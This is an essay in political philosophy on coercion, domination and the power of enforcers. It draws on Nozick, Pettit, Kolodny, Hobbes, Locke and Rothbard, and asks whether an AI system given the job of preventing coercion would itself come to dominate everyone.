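# Preventing coercion between humans as a source of pervasive AI control

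## Coercion, domination and the power needed to stop them

Coercion is getting someone to act, or not to act, by force or by a threat that leaves them no acceptable alternative. Robbers, slave owners and violent husbands coerce people. Governments do too, and most political philosophers have accepted that they must, because a government that could not compel anyone could not stop robbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces this view through Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Immanuel Kant. Kant described coercion against someone who is violating another person's rights as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom.

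These philosophers had kings and magistrates in mind. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed giving an AI system the same job of stopping people from killing, robbing or enslaving one another while otherwise leaving them alone. A human ruler and an AI system would face the same difficulty in doing this job, as one example shows.

Suppose a society wants to ensure that nobody ever enslaves anybody. It needs an enforcer, which could be a person, a state or an AI system, with the power to stop coercion. The enforcer must be stronger than the strongest would-be slaver. It must also be able to overpower everyone else, because it can't reliably tell who is a slaver or who will become one. That includes people who never wanted to own a slave and the people it is meant to protect. Their safety from the enforcer then depends on whatever restrains it, if anything does.

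Hobbes accepted this and argued for a sovereign with absolute power, but many later thinkers have tried to avoid the problem. How serious the problem is depends on what counts as coercion and on whether power is harmful even when nobody misuses it.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Philosophers wrote little about what coercion actually is until 1969, when Robert Nozick published his essay "Coercion". (Nozick later became the best-known defender of the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract.) His account, somewhat simplified, has six conditions. Take a robber who stops a woman in an alley and demands her wallet. He coerces her if and only if:

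1. he aims to keep her from holding on to the wallet;
2. he communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim is that if she holds on to it, he will do something that makes holding on less desirable to her than giving it up;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she gives the wallet up;
6. part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The last condition rules out some odd cases. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a victim who thinks the robber's gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. On this account, the robber has not coerced him. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, describes a gunman who shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" His target stops, but only because she has noticed a rock hanging above the path and thinks he is warning her about it. This isn't coercion either, because she never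 understood that he was threatening her. Whether someone has been coerced, on Nozick's account, therefore depends partly on what the victim believed and why they acted, which an outsider can't easily observe.

Most of the difficulty comes from condition 3. In both threats and offers, one person tells another that what happens next depends on how the second person responds. The usual distinction is that a threat would leave someone worse off for refusing, while an offer would leave them better off for accepting. This requires a point of comparison, so Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline course of events.

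Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether refusing it leaves a person below the baseline. People who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so the robber threatens the woman because she will end up below the baseline if she refuses. A travel agent who says "pay me and you get a holiday; otherwise you don't" is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays without paying and a customer who refuses is no worse off than before. But if every citizen were entitled to one free holiday a year and the agent were the official who hands them out, the same words would be extortion, because a customer who refused would lose a holiday he was entitled to.

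In the robber's case it makes no difference whether the baseline is statistical (what usually happens) or moral (what ought to happen), but Nozick found a case where it does. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a particular thing. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave can only gain from it, but a threat by the moral baseline, since nobody should be beating or owning him in the first place. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

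Preference is an unreliable guide, though. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted it to settle every case, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this would mean that a power company coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer's account, which the entry treats as the current standard, instead sets two conditions. The proposal must threaten to leave someone worse off than they *ought* to be, typically by violating their rights, and it must leave them no reasonable choice but to give in.

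An enforcer has to take a side in this dispute. If it uses the statistical baseline, it will leave alone any abuser who has kept at it long enough for the abuse to become normal. If it uses the moral baseline, it needs a theory of what people owe one another before it can tell a crime from a bargain. Kiener compares an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Both threaten the same penalty, so the enforcer has to tell them apart on other grounds. David Zimmerman gives the example of a destitute islander who accepts work for a pittance. That may be a mere offer, but Zimmerman calls it coercive if the employer is also stopping her from leaving the island, say by preventing anyone from building boats. The enforcer would therefore have to know why she can't leave, as well as what she is paid. Even a rule to "stop coercion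 and nothing else" depends on a view about who is entitled to what, so it isn't neutral.

Defining coercion against a moral baseline creates another problem. On the views that Kiener calls moralised, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces nobody. On non-moralised views, the officer coerces just as a robber would, but has a good excuse. Non-moralised views are much safer for judging enforcers, because on a moralised view an enforcer that is sure of its own legitimacy could use force on half the population and sincerely report that coercion had disappeared.

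Nozick's essay also left out physical force, such as dragging someone away or locking them up. Many philosophers followed him, but the omission is a problem when discussing enforcers, who often use such force. Anderson (2011) treats coercion as the power to enforce one's decisions about what others will do, and he thinks this explains why a state's authority depends on a monopoly of the right to coerce. On this account, coercion depends on a difference in strength that the coercer either creates or already has. An enforcer that aims to stop coercion everywhere therefore has to be stronger than every coercer.

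### The kindly master

Suppose a slave owner never threatens anyone, lets his slave live as he pleases, and would be ashamed to hit him. The owner doesn't meet even the first of Nozick's conditions for coercion, because he makes no demand. Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher and the leading modern defender of the "republican" theory of freedom, thinks the slave is still unfree.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, relies on the concepts of interference and domination. One agent *interferes* with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. A person is *dominated* when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, whether or not that power is used. A kindly master who doesn't interfere still dominates his slave, because the slave can do as he likes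 only for as long as the master allows it. Pettit's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), finds the same thought among the American colonists of the eighteenth century, who reasoned that London might be taking only a penny in tax, but a parliament that could take one penny at will could also take their last.

Pettit sees two reasons for concern about a kind master's power over a slave. The first is that the master may sell the slave or grow cruel with age, and this reason gets stronger as the danger becomes more likely. The second is that the master holds the power now, however unlikely he is to misuse it. Readers who don't share Pettit's intuition about the second reason can still reach much of his conclusion from the first, because most powers pass from one person to another and will eventually reach someone unkind.

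A rule against *using* the power wouldn't affect the kindly master, who doesn't use it, so an enforcer would have to take the power away. Pettit accepts this and gives the job to law, which he compares to antibodies, whose presence makes a body immune whether or not an infection ever comes. He doesn't demand perfect protection. It is enough if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and sometimes social norms will do what law does not. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, he and Frank Lovett likewise accept that nobody can block interference altogether, and they ask for institutions that make freedom from domination as probable as possible. Even so, an enforcer that must remove the power to interfere has much more to do than one that acts only when someone makes a threat.

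### Curing one kind of domination with another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that the Roman term *dominium* means domination by private parties and *imperium* means domination by the state. Pettit also calls these horizontal and vertical domination.

Ending private domination tends to give the state the power to dominate. To end a husband's power over his wife, an employer's over his staff or a warden's over his prisoners, a state needs family, employment and prison law, along with courts and police who can enforce it. The state must be stronger than anyone it restrains. One body then has power over everyone, whereas before, many masters each had power over a few people. The state's power is also harder to escape, because a wife may leave her husband if the law lets her, but nearly everyone who leaves one state enters another. Pettit called the state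 a "two-edged sword" in 2003 and warned that it could become a worse danger to freedom than anything it guards against.

The argument about the kindly master also applies to a well-meaning enforcer. If a slave is unfree under an owner who would never hurt him, then a population is unfree under a police force, a king or a machine that would never hurt it but could do so at will.

Pettit's answer is to let people contest the enforcer's power over them. He identifies three ways in which a state might hold arbitrary power. It might prevent citizens from leaving, so he proposes a constitutional right to leave. It might target individuals, so he proposes general laws, applied evenly and upheld by independent courts. And it might impose whatever general laws it likes, so citizens need elections and the freedom to challenge the government in the courts, in the media and in the streets. He judges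 success by a "tough-luck" test. If a prison is built behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that the decision was bad luck under a fair procedure, and that it did not depend on any official's hostility.

Niko Kolodny, in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, objects that this only moves the problem. If the people can check the state, nothing checks the people, and they could turn on any one of their members. The problem also arises without a state. For any person, some group of others could stop her from doing something if they combined, which the political theorist Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. If being exposed to such a group is domination, everyone is always dominated, and complaining about it becomes pointless.

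Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. The possibility *that* a group hostile to someone will form doesn't make interference possible *for* any agent, because the group doesn't exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination illustrates the difference with two examples. A class of students could drive their professor out if they all acted at once, but no student can count on the others to join in, so the professor has little to fear. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is dominated by the people there, because they are ready to act as a group: every diner knows that the staff and the other diners would back an attempt to throw him out. On Pettit's account, citizens checking their government are more like the students. They have ready-made plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for persecuting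 a neighbour, just as following the rules of the road doesn't give drivers a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

Kolodny replies that the people needn't attack anyone themselves, since they can stop checking the state and let it attack. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the state doesn't imply a plan for ceasing to check it. This seems the weakest part of his case, because people don't need a plan to stop caring about an unpopular minority. Enough of them can lose interest one at a time. Pettit could call this neglect rather than domination *by the people*, and he would be right by his definitions, but the minority would still face an unchecked state.

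Pettit's defence of the public also applies only to scattered people, who fail to dominate because they lack a shared plan and don't know whether others would join them. An enforcer is already organised, knows its own strength and can usually make new plans. The defence therefore doesn't excuse the enforcer, whether or not Kolodny is right about the public.

Kolodny's theory gives less reason to object to enforcers, perhaps too little. He thinks the main evil is inferiority to other people. In *Replies*, he describes the remedy as arranging things so that nobody has greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others. But on his account, only natural persons can be inferior or superior to one another. The complaint against a state is therefore really a complaint against its officials, and it would not apply to an enforcer with no people behind it. Kolodny grants, however, that subjection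 to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, which brings Pettit's problem back.

### Scope and reach

People who propose a limited enforcer usually mean that its *scope*, the list of acts it is allowed to stop, is short. But an enforcer with a narrow scope may still need a wide *reach*, which is the range of people, places and information it must be able to watch or control to stop those acts.

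A law that forbids only holding another person captive is narrow, but enforcing it without missing a single case requires some way of knowing what happens behind every door, including the doors of the millions of people who are holding nobody. A captor can use any cellar, farmhouse, ship or flat and will hide what he is doing, and the captive can't call the police. A parking code might have a hundred rules, but a warden can enforce all of them by walking down the street, because parked cars are in plain view.

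To prevent threats, an enforcer also has to monitor conversation. The words "your money or your life" might come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion notes, from a drug company selling a life-saving medicine. To tell the two apart, the enforcer has to know who is speaking, what the speaker controls and what the listener is entitled to. If it applies Nozick's conditions strictly, it also has to know what the speaker intends and why the listener gave in. If it must prevent domination as well, it has to track who *could* interfere with whom, even among people who have not interfered with anyone.

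Reach depends as much on when the enforcer acts. Most criminal law punishes after the act. The state announces a penalty and relies mostly on victims and witnesses to notice crimes. An investigation starts from a known crime and works towards a few suspects, so the police can leave most people alone most of the time. The announced penalty is itself a conditional threat to everybody. It doesn't deter people who expect to get away with the crime or don't care what happens to them afterwards, and punishing a murderer doesn't save the victim.

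Prevention is attractive in those cases, but an enforcer that wants to prevent an act has no crime or complaint to investigate, and until it knows more, everyone is a possible offender. It also has to rely less on penalties and more on physical obstacles. Prisons use both, since inmates stay in partly because escape is punished and partly because of the walls. States already take some preventive measures outside prisons. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen counted the detention of suspects and the internment of potential enemies among the state's coercive acts, and neither requires a conviction. The fewer failures an enforcer can tolerate, and the more people there are who might offend, the closer it has to come to watching everyone all the time.

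Prevention of this sort can also be almost invisible. Nozick thought that a man who doesn't know the police would catch him is unfree to rob the bank, even though nobody is coercing him. An enforcer that quietly made bank robbery impossible, without threatening anyone, would also coerce nobody by the conditions of Nozick's 1969 essay. It would be interfering by Pettit's definitions, since it removes an option. Few people would miss the option of robbing banks. But if the enforcer could remove other options just as quietly, with nobody in a position to object, it would dominate everyone within its reach, including people who never noticed it.

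## Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the English Parliament tried and beheaded Charles I. He blamed the civil war on disagreement about who was in charge, and he argued that people should hand all their power to a single sovereign, which could be a king or an assembly. He knew that the sovereign might mistreat them, but he thought they would be far worse off without one and that any attempt to limit its power would end in more fighting.

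### Why people fight

Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by teaming up with others. So no one can stay safe through their own strength alone, and even the weakest can hope to get what they want.

He then gives three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain and distrust makes them attack for safety. People who want glory will fight over a smile or a difference of opinion.

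Distrust is the most troubling of these causes because it gives peaceful people a reason to attack. Suppose a man would be content with a small farm. He knows that others may try to take it, and that a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake and will keep getting stronger. If he only defends himself, he will eventually lose. It is safer to overpower his neighbours first, and they can reason the same way about him.

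Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as we call the weather foul when it is likely to rain for days. Few people will plant, build or trade if they expect someone to take the proceeds. He reminds readers who think this too gloomy that they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants and children, even in a country with laws and armed officers.

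Hobbes admits that the whole world was probably never in the state of nature at once. One of his examples of that state is the kings of his own day, who have no ruler above them and point guns at one another across their borders. But he adds that their subjects don't suffer as lone individuals would, because each king protects industry at home. This makes his argument harder to use to justify a world government, since it implies that large groups can live tolerably without a common ruler.

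### Why promises fail

People in this condition can't simply agree to stop. If two of them promise to disarm, whoever disarms first has no assurance that the other will follow, and may leave himself defenseless against an enemy. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Alliances don't solve the problem either. A slightly larger alliance can beat a small one, a large one will quarrel over how to use its strength, and one that forms against a common enemy tends to fall apart after it wins.

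Hobbes concludes that people need a permanent power strong enough to frighten all of them. To create it, each person promises every other to give the same man or assembly his right to govern himself, provided the others do too. The sovereign promises nothing, so it can't break the agreement.

If promises are worthless without someone to enforce them, the promise that creates the sovereign is worthless too, because no sovereign exists yet to enforce it. The philosopher Jean Hampton answered this objection in her 1986 book on Hobbes by arguing that people don't need a binding promise to create a sovereign. They may disagree about who should rule, but each would rather obey the same ruler as everyone else than have no ruler at all. Once enough people obey one candidate, the rest have a reason to join them. Hobbes also allows for conquest, in which the losers promise obedience in return for their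 lives, and the conqueror already has the power to enforce that promise.

### A game with a penalty

A simple game shows the effect of the sovereign's power to punish. Two farmers each choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. The table gives one farmer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The neighbour stays peaceful | The neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays peaceful** | 3 | 0 |
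| **She attacks** | 4 | 1 |

If her neighbour is peaceful, attacking gets her 4 instead of 3. If he attacks, fighting back gets her 1 instead of 0. She does better by attacking in both cases, and so does he. They both attack and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

An enforcer now imposes a penalty of 2 on an attacker with probability *q*, which lowers a farmer's expected payoff from attacking by 2*q*. If her neighbour is peaceful, she expects 4 − 2*q* from attacking and 3 from staying peaceful. If her neighbour attacks, she expects 1 − 2*q* from attacking and 0 from staying peaceful. Peace is therefore the better choice in both cases when *q* is above one half. Both farmers then stay peaceful and get 3 each, and the enforcer never has to penalise anyone.

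Attacking gains her exactly 1 in either case, so any penalty will work if the penalty multiplied by *q* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 10, the enforcer needs to catch only slightly more than one attacker in ten, so harsh punishment can make up for poor surveillance. If the enforcer also penalises peaceful farmers by mistake, with probability *r*, the original penalty of 2 works only when *q* − *r* is above one half. No penalty, however harsh, deters anyone if the enforcer is as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty.

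The game assumes that both farmers would attack a neighbour they knew was harmless. Gregory Kavka, whose book on Hobbes came out in 1986, called such people "dominators" and distinguished them from "moderates", who want conquest only for safety. Suppose a moderate gets 2 instead of 4 for attacking a peaceful neighbour. She will then prefer peace as long as she thinks her neighbour is more likely than not to be peaceful. If she puts the chance of an attack at 60%, she will strike first, but a chance of just over one in ten of a penalty of 2 is enough to deter her. A population of moderates needs much less enforcement than Hobbes asks for, provided they can recognise one another.

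The enforcer has to be able to penalise either farmer, because either might attack. That power also lets it rob either of them. If it threatens a peaceful farmer with the penalty of 2 unless she pays, she will pay anything less than 2. A demand just under 2 leaves her with slightly more than 1, which is about what she had in the war. An enforcer with a penalty of 10 could take all 3 that she has in peace. Robbing her is also easier than protecting her, because the enforcer has to find out who attacked whom but already knows who hasn't paid. Harsher penalties reduce the need to watch people, but they also make the enforcer more dangerous to them.

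### What the sovereign may do

The sovereign has to stop its subjects from attacking one another and defend them against foreigners. Hobbes derives very wide powers from this seemingly narrow job with the single principle that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. The sovereign also judges what the means are, and it may act to prevent trouble as well as to restore order afterwards.

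Hobbes's sovereign makes the rules of property, decides all legal disputes, commands the army, raises taxes, appoints officials and chooses between war and peace. It may punish people for acts that no law forbade. Since people fight over slights, it also hands out titles and decides what signs of respect people owe one another.

Hobbes's sovereign also controls opinion. Hobbes reasons that people act on what they believe, so whoever has to keep the peace must govern belief. The sovereign therefore decides who may speak to crowds and who examines books before publication. Hobbes denies that this would suppress the truth, because he thinks a doctrine that threatens peace can't be true. This is hard to accept, since an accurate report that the king's ministers have stolen the grain reserves could start a riot.

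Hobbes also argues that the sovereign can't safely give up any of its main powers. Courts are useless without soldiers to enforce their judgments, and soldiers are useless without money to pay them. If someone else controls religious doctrine, fear of spirits may drive people to rebel. By chapter 30 the sovereign's job has also grown, because the "safety of the people" now includes both keeping them alive and all the other contentments of life that they can get by lawful work. The sovereign must also set aside regular days for teaching people their duties, including the duty not to dispute its power.

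A sovereign could use these powers to run a totalitarian state, but Hobbes doesn't recommend one. Malcolm (2016) points out in *Thomas Hobbes* that Hobbes offers no argument for enlisting every part of citizens' lives in a political project. The state provides security, and people living under it pursue their own goals. But the sovereign can still intervene in any part of worldly life when it sees a need, and nobody else decides whether the need is real.

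### What remains free

Subjects may do whatever the law doesn't mention. Hobbes's examples include buying and selling, choosing a home, a diet and a trade, and raising children as one thinks fit. He expects many such freedoms because no state could write enough rules to cover everything people say and do. But the sovereign can take them away. He notes that Englishmen could use force to evict someone wrongfully occupying their land until a statute ended that liberty. These freedoms resemble those of Pettit's slave with a kindly master, because they last only as long as someone more powerful allows.

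No law can remove a person's right to resist anyone who comes to kill, wound or imprison him, even if a court has justly condemned him. Hobbes reasons that people accept a sovereign to stay alive, so they can't have meant to give up defending their lives. He adds that everyone already recognises this, which is why armed men escort criminals to the gallows. For the same reason, nobody has to confess to a crime without a promise of pardon, or obey an order to kill himself.

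This right gives people limited protection. The condemned man may fight his guards, but the sovereign does him no wrong by killing him, even if he is innocent. His neighbours may not help him, because a sovereign whose subjects could rescue one another could not protect anybody. Hobbes makes an exception for people who have already rebelled together and all face death. They may defend one another unless the sovereign offers them a pardon. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. If it loses a war and can no longer protect them, they may look for protection elsewhere.

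### The regress argument

Hobbes argues in chapter 29 that the sovereign couldn't have the same powers under a law that limits how it uses them. Suppose a law forbids the king to tax people without their consent, but he does it anyway and claims that the law allows it. If the king decides whether he has broken the law, the law doesn't limit him. If a court decides and can punish him, the court is the real sovereign. If another law limits the court, someone else has to judge the court, and the chain either goes on forever or ends with someone whom nobody can judge.

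Hobbes thinks that dividing power is just as hopeless. If one body raises money, another commands the army and a third has to agree to the laws, the country has three factions instead of a government. He compares it to a man he once saw who had another man, with his own head and arms, growing out of his side, and says the comparison would have been exact if a third had been growing out of the other side. He believes that England would never have fallen into civil war if people hadn't first thought that King, Lords and Commons shared power.

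The United States is a good test because it divides power in roughly this way. The Supreme Court can strike down a law, but it has no army. The president commands the army, but Congress pays for it and can remove both presidents and judges. Congress and the states can overrule the Court by amending the Constitution. Each body has the last word on some matters and must accept another body's decision on others. The regress argument assumes that anyone who can judge the king on one question must stand above him on all of them, but this isn't true in the American system.

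*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, a chapter on Hobbes's argument, argues that such systems may escape the regress if definite rules settle who decides what, provided that whoever has the authority to make a decision also has the power to enforce it. If the Court rules against the president but the soldiers still obey the president, the Court has no effective authority.

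The rules can also fail to settle a dispute. In 1861 the American states disagreed about whether a state could leave the Union, no institution could give an answer that both sides would accept, and they fought a civil war over it. Hobbes would have called this proof of his view. But it was one civil war in more than two centuries, and absolute monarchies have had many. The record suggests that divided government is riskier when people disagree about the rules themselves, a much weaker claim than Hobbes's.

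Hampton found a deeper problem in Hobbes's theory. People keep the right to defend their lives and owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them, so each of them must judge whether it still does. The regress argument implies that whoever judges the sovereign is above it, which puts the subjects above their ruler. Hampton concluded that Hobbes had failed to justify absolute rule, and that his sovereign is closer to an employee whom the people can dismiss.

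Dismissing a ruler is hard, however, even when everyone wants to. Kavka described a tyrant whom all his subjects hate, including his soldiers. Each of them obeys because he expects the others to obey and to punish him if he doesn't. The tyrant's power consists entirely of their obedience, so he would lose it if they all stopped at once. This helps to explain how a constitution can restrain a ruler without anyone stronger standing over him. If people all know that a president must leave office on a certain day, they also know when to stop obeying him. This restraint works only because human rulers need other humans to carry out their orders. Refusing to obey would not stop an enforcer that could act without them.

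### Polecats and lions

In his second treatise on government (1689), John Locke gave a famous reply to the case for absolute rule. He wrote that people who set up a ruler above the law to protect them from one another are taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe "to be devoured by lions". He argued that a man facing a ruler who commands 100,000 men is in much more danger than one facing 100,000 separate individuals, and has also given up his means of defence. Because an absolute king and his subjects have no common judge between them, they are still in the state of nature by Locke's definition, and the subjects now face a stronger enemy.

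Hobbes anticipated this complaint and replied that life is never free of inconvenience, and that the worst any government does to the people in general is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. He also thought that a ruler has little to gain from weakening his own subjects. But in the farmers' game, whether the enforcer is better than war depends on how much it can take. An enforcer that can threaten the farmers with a loss of 2 leaves them about as well off as they were in the war, and a much stronger one can leave them worse off. Some twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own subjects in peacetime, so it is hard to believe that civil war is always worse.

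Locke thought that absolute power could be limited to particular purposes. A general can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon and can hang him for deserting, but he can't take a penny of the soldier's money. But the general has a government above him that will punish him if he steals, and a sovereign doesn't. Locke's answer was that the people keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust, a right they can use only if they are strong enough and can act together.

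In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), the political scientist Barry Weingast restated the dilemma in economic terms. He observed that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth, and he looked for arrangements that would let a government credibly promise not to. A written promise isn't enough, since whoever is in power can break it. The limits have to be self-enforcing, meaning that it must be in officials' own interest to respect them.

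Weingast found part of the answer in the federalism of the United States and in a similar division of authority in England. Where local governments control much of the economy and goods and people can move freely between them, a town that taxes its merchants too heavily will lose them to other towns. This works without a court having to punish the town, but the national government has to leave local governments their authority and let merchants move between them.

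## Nozick's minimal state

Hobbes's subjects create their sovereign on purpose or submit to one after losing a war. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that a state could also arise by accident, without violating anyone's rights, as people bought protection from private companies. This state would be minimal, and Nozick thought nothing could justify a larger one. He also thought a minimal state was worth wanting, because people could form many kinds of communities inside it.

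Nozick was answering anarchists such as Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private companies to replace the state altogether. The two had a long conversation in the late 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* credits Rothbard's criticism of the state with leading Nozick to the project. As the philosopher Eric Mack recounts it, Rothbard objected that a minimal state claims to use force only to protect rights, yet can't exist without violating them, because it makes peaceful people pay for the protection of others and punishes anyone who enforces justice privately, even someone who has caught the right thief and given him a fair penalty.

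Nozick couldn't reply that the state prevents more violations than it commits, because he thought of rights as "side constraints", which nobody may breach even to prevent more breaches. For example, the authorities may not punish an innocent man even if a mob will otherwise burn down part of a town. On this view, an enforcer can't justify its power just by pointing to the coercion it prevents.

### From protection companies to a state

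Nozick starts from Locke's state of nature, where people may defend their rights and punish whoever violates them. But people judge their own cases, exaggerate the harm done to them and answer revenge with more revenge, and the weak can't punish anyone. Neighbours therefore promise to defend one another. Everyone is then always on call, and any quarrelsome member can summon the rest, so some people go into business selling protection.

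A company has to settle disputes between its own clients or it will break up. To avoid being drawn into feuds, it also refuses to defend a client who takes revenge without its permission. Private force therefore begins to disappear before anything like a state exists.

Sooner or later two companies will disagree about a case, with one defending its client and the other trying to punish him. If they fight and the same one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or change companies until each company has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of expensive battles and agree on a court to settle their disagreements. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system. The value of protection, unlike that of most goods, depends on how strong everyone else's protection is, so a second-best army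 may be useless against the best.

Nozick calls the winner the dominant protective association. It isn't a state yet, because some people still use force without its permission and only paying clients get protection. He describes an intermediate stage, the "ultraminimal state", which has a monopoly of force (except for immediate self-defence) but protects only people who pay. He has to show that the association may take this monopoly, and that it must then protect everyone. Both claims depend on how it may treat "independents", the few people who never joined.

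### Ruth and the stolen horse

Ruth is an independent, and someone has stolen her horse. Whenever she is robbed, she asks her neighbours whom they suspect and breaks the arm of the person they name most often. Suppose this method finds the real thief six times in ten. This time the neighbours name Tom, a client of the dominant company, which doesn't know whether he did it.

The company could let Ruth go ahead, investigate afterwards and punish her if Tom turns out to be innocent. But Tom would have a broken arm by then, and a harsher independent might have killed him. Nozick argues that making Ruth compensate him isn't enough either, because people would still be afraid. If a stranger tells a man, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the man will spend the month afraid, even if he thinks $2,000 is a fair price for a broken arm. Everyone else who might be next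 is frightened too, and nobody compensates them. Nozick concludes that people may prohibit acts that cause this kind of general fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the question of whether there is any right against fear. If there isn't, it is hard to see how other people's fear could limit what Ruth may do.

The company announces that it will punish anyone who punishes a client by a method it considers unreliable. Over ten such cases, the ban stops Ruth from breaking the arms of four innocent people and six thieves. If thieves deserve broken arms, she would have given those six only what they deserved. Nozick answers that nobody has to submit to punishment until someone has established his guilt, and that Tom may appoint the company to insist on this for him.

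It is less clear how reliable a method has to be. Nozick considers a fixed limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But a tradition that treats the theft of a pin as a violation of rights has no obvious place to put the limit. In practice, the company chooses how much accuracy to require, and it will ban Ruth's method if it demands 90% but allow it if it demands 55%.

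The ban leaves Ruth with no way to punish a client who robs her. Nozick compares this with forbidding an epileptic to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so the people who feel safer with him off the road should make up for his disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation. It applies to important activities that almost everyone does, though some do them more dangerously than others, so it doesn't require anyone to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours.

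The cheapest way to compensate Ruth is to protect her. Say a basic policy costs $500 a year and she used to spend $200 a year on catching thieves herself. The company can charge her the $200 she no longer has to spend, and its clients pay the other $300. Once it has done this for every independent, it protects nearly everyone in the territory against its clients, and Nozick counts it as a minimal state. He denies that this is redistribution, because the clients are paying for a disadvantage they imposed. The company's monopoly still isn't quite complete, because it has no right to stop Ruth from using her method on another independent, which puts no client at risk.

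### Judging rivals in advance

To protect Tom, the company bans Ruth's method, which requires it to decide who else may use force. It stops Ruth before she has hurt anybody. The rule it announces is narrow, but it applies from the start to every rival enforcer, including those whose methods are good. To find out which ones are good, the company has to examine every private court, posse and angry parent that might punish a client.

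Nobody examines the company in the same way, so it is the final judge of its own reliability, like Hobbes's king deciding whether he has broken the law. Nozick says the company claims no special right, since anyone may resist an unreliable procedure. It is simply the only party strong enough to impose its opinion on everyone else. If Ruth thinks the company's courts convict too many innocent people, she has as much right to resist them as they have to stop her, but she will lose.

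Ruth might try to act earlier and stop people from joining the company before it gets so strong. Nozick rules this out because he thinks people may not forbid an act that can lead to harm only if someone later decides to do wrong. Joining a company does harm only if the company later abuses its strength, whereas Ruth's method may injure an innocent man even if she means well. The distinction is sensible in everyday life, where it stops the police from arresting people for buying kitchen knives. Applied to power, it means that people have to wait for the abuse, and by then they may be too weak to resist. Anyone who shares Pettit's view that unchecked power is already domination will think it is too late as soon as the company becomes dominant.

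Compensation at least makes prevention cost the enforcer money. Nozick also discusses confining people who seem likely to commit crimes, and suggests their compensation might include a pleasant fenced area with resort hotels. An enforcer that had to pay for this would have a good reason to confine very few people. But Ruth can't make the enforcer pay, so someone else would have to.

### Rothbard and Childs

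Rothbard replied in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. He pointed out that no existing state arose in the way Nozick describes. Rothbard thought that the derivation therefore justifies no actual government, even if it works, and that Nozick should want to abolish them all and see what the market produces. He also argued that if protection naturally tends towards monopoly, some states should have grown out of protection businesses with voluntary customers, but none did.

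Nozick can answer that he only needed to show that a state *could* arise without violating rights. This is enough to refute an anarchist who thinks every possible state is immoral. But he also claimed that a state *would* arise from anarchy this way, and the historical record counts against that. And even if a state could arise without violating rights, that does not excuse one that began with conquest.

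Rothbard also objects to using force against people merely because they pose a risk. He would allow it only against someone who is violating a person's rights or is clearly about to. If people may stop Ruth because her method might go wrong, he sees no limit to whom else they may stop. His own rule seems too strict, since hardly anyone wants the police to wait until a drunk driver swerves towards a child. But unlike police who stop drunk drivers, the company is banning its competitors.

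Rothbard also denies that compensation makes the ban permissible. If a man drives off in someone's car and leaves its full price on the doorstep, he is still a thief. Nozick considers a version of this objection, which says that either the company has a right to stop Ruth and owes her nothing, or it has no such right and should leave her alone. He replies that the company may have a right to stop her only if it compensates her. This is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the company may override her right to punish a thief at all. Protection is also poor compensation for someone who stayed independent because she didn't want to rely on the company. Nozick's principle requires clients only to make up for her disadvantage compared with a normal situation, and that disadvantage may be much less than what she thinks she has lost.

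*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that the derivation fails at every step. A central problem, according to the paper, is that Nozick implicitly relies on restricted natural rights rather than absolute rights or rights that are absolute within bounds. Weaker rights make a minimal state easier to justify, but they may do the same for a larger one. If payment can make it permissible to override Ruth's rights for security, someone will ask why it can't do so for health or education.

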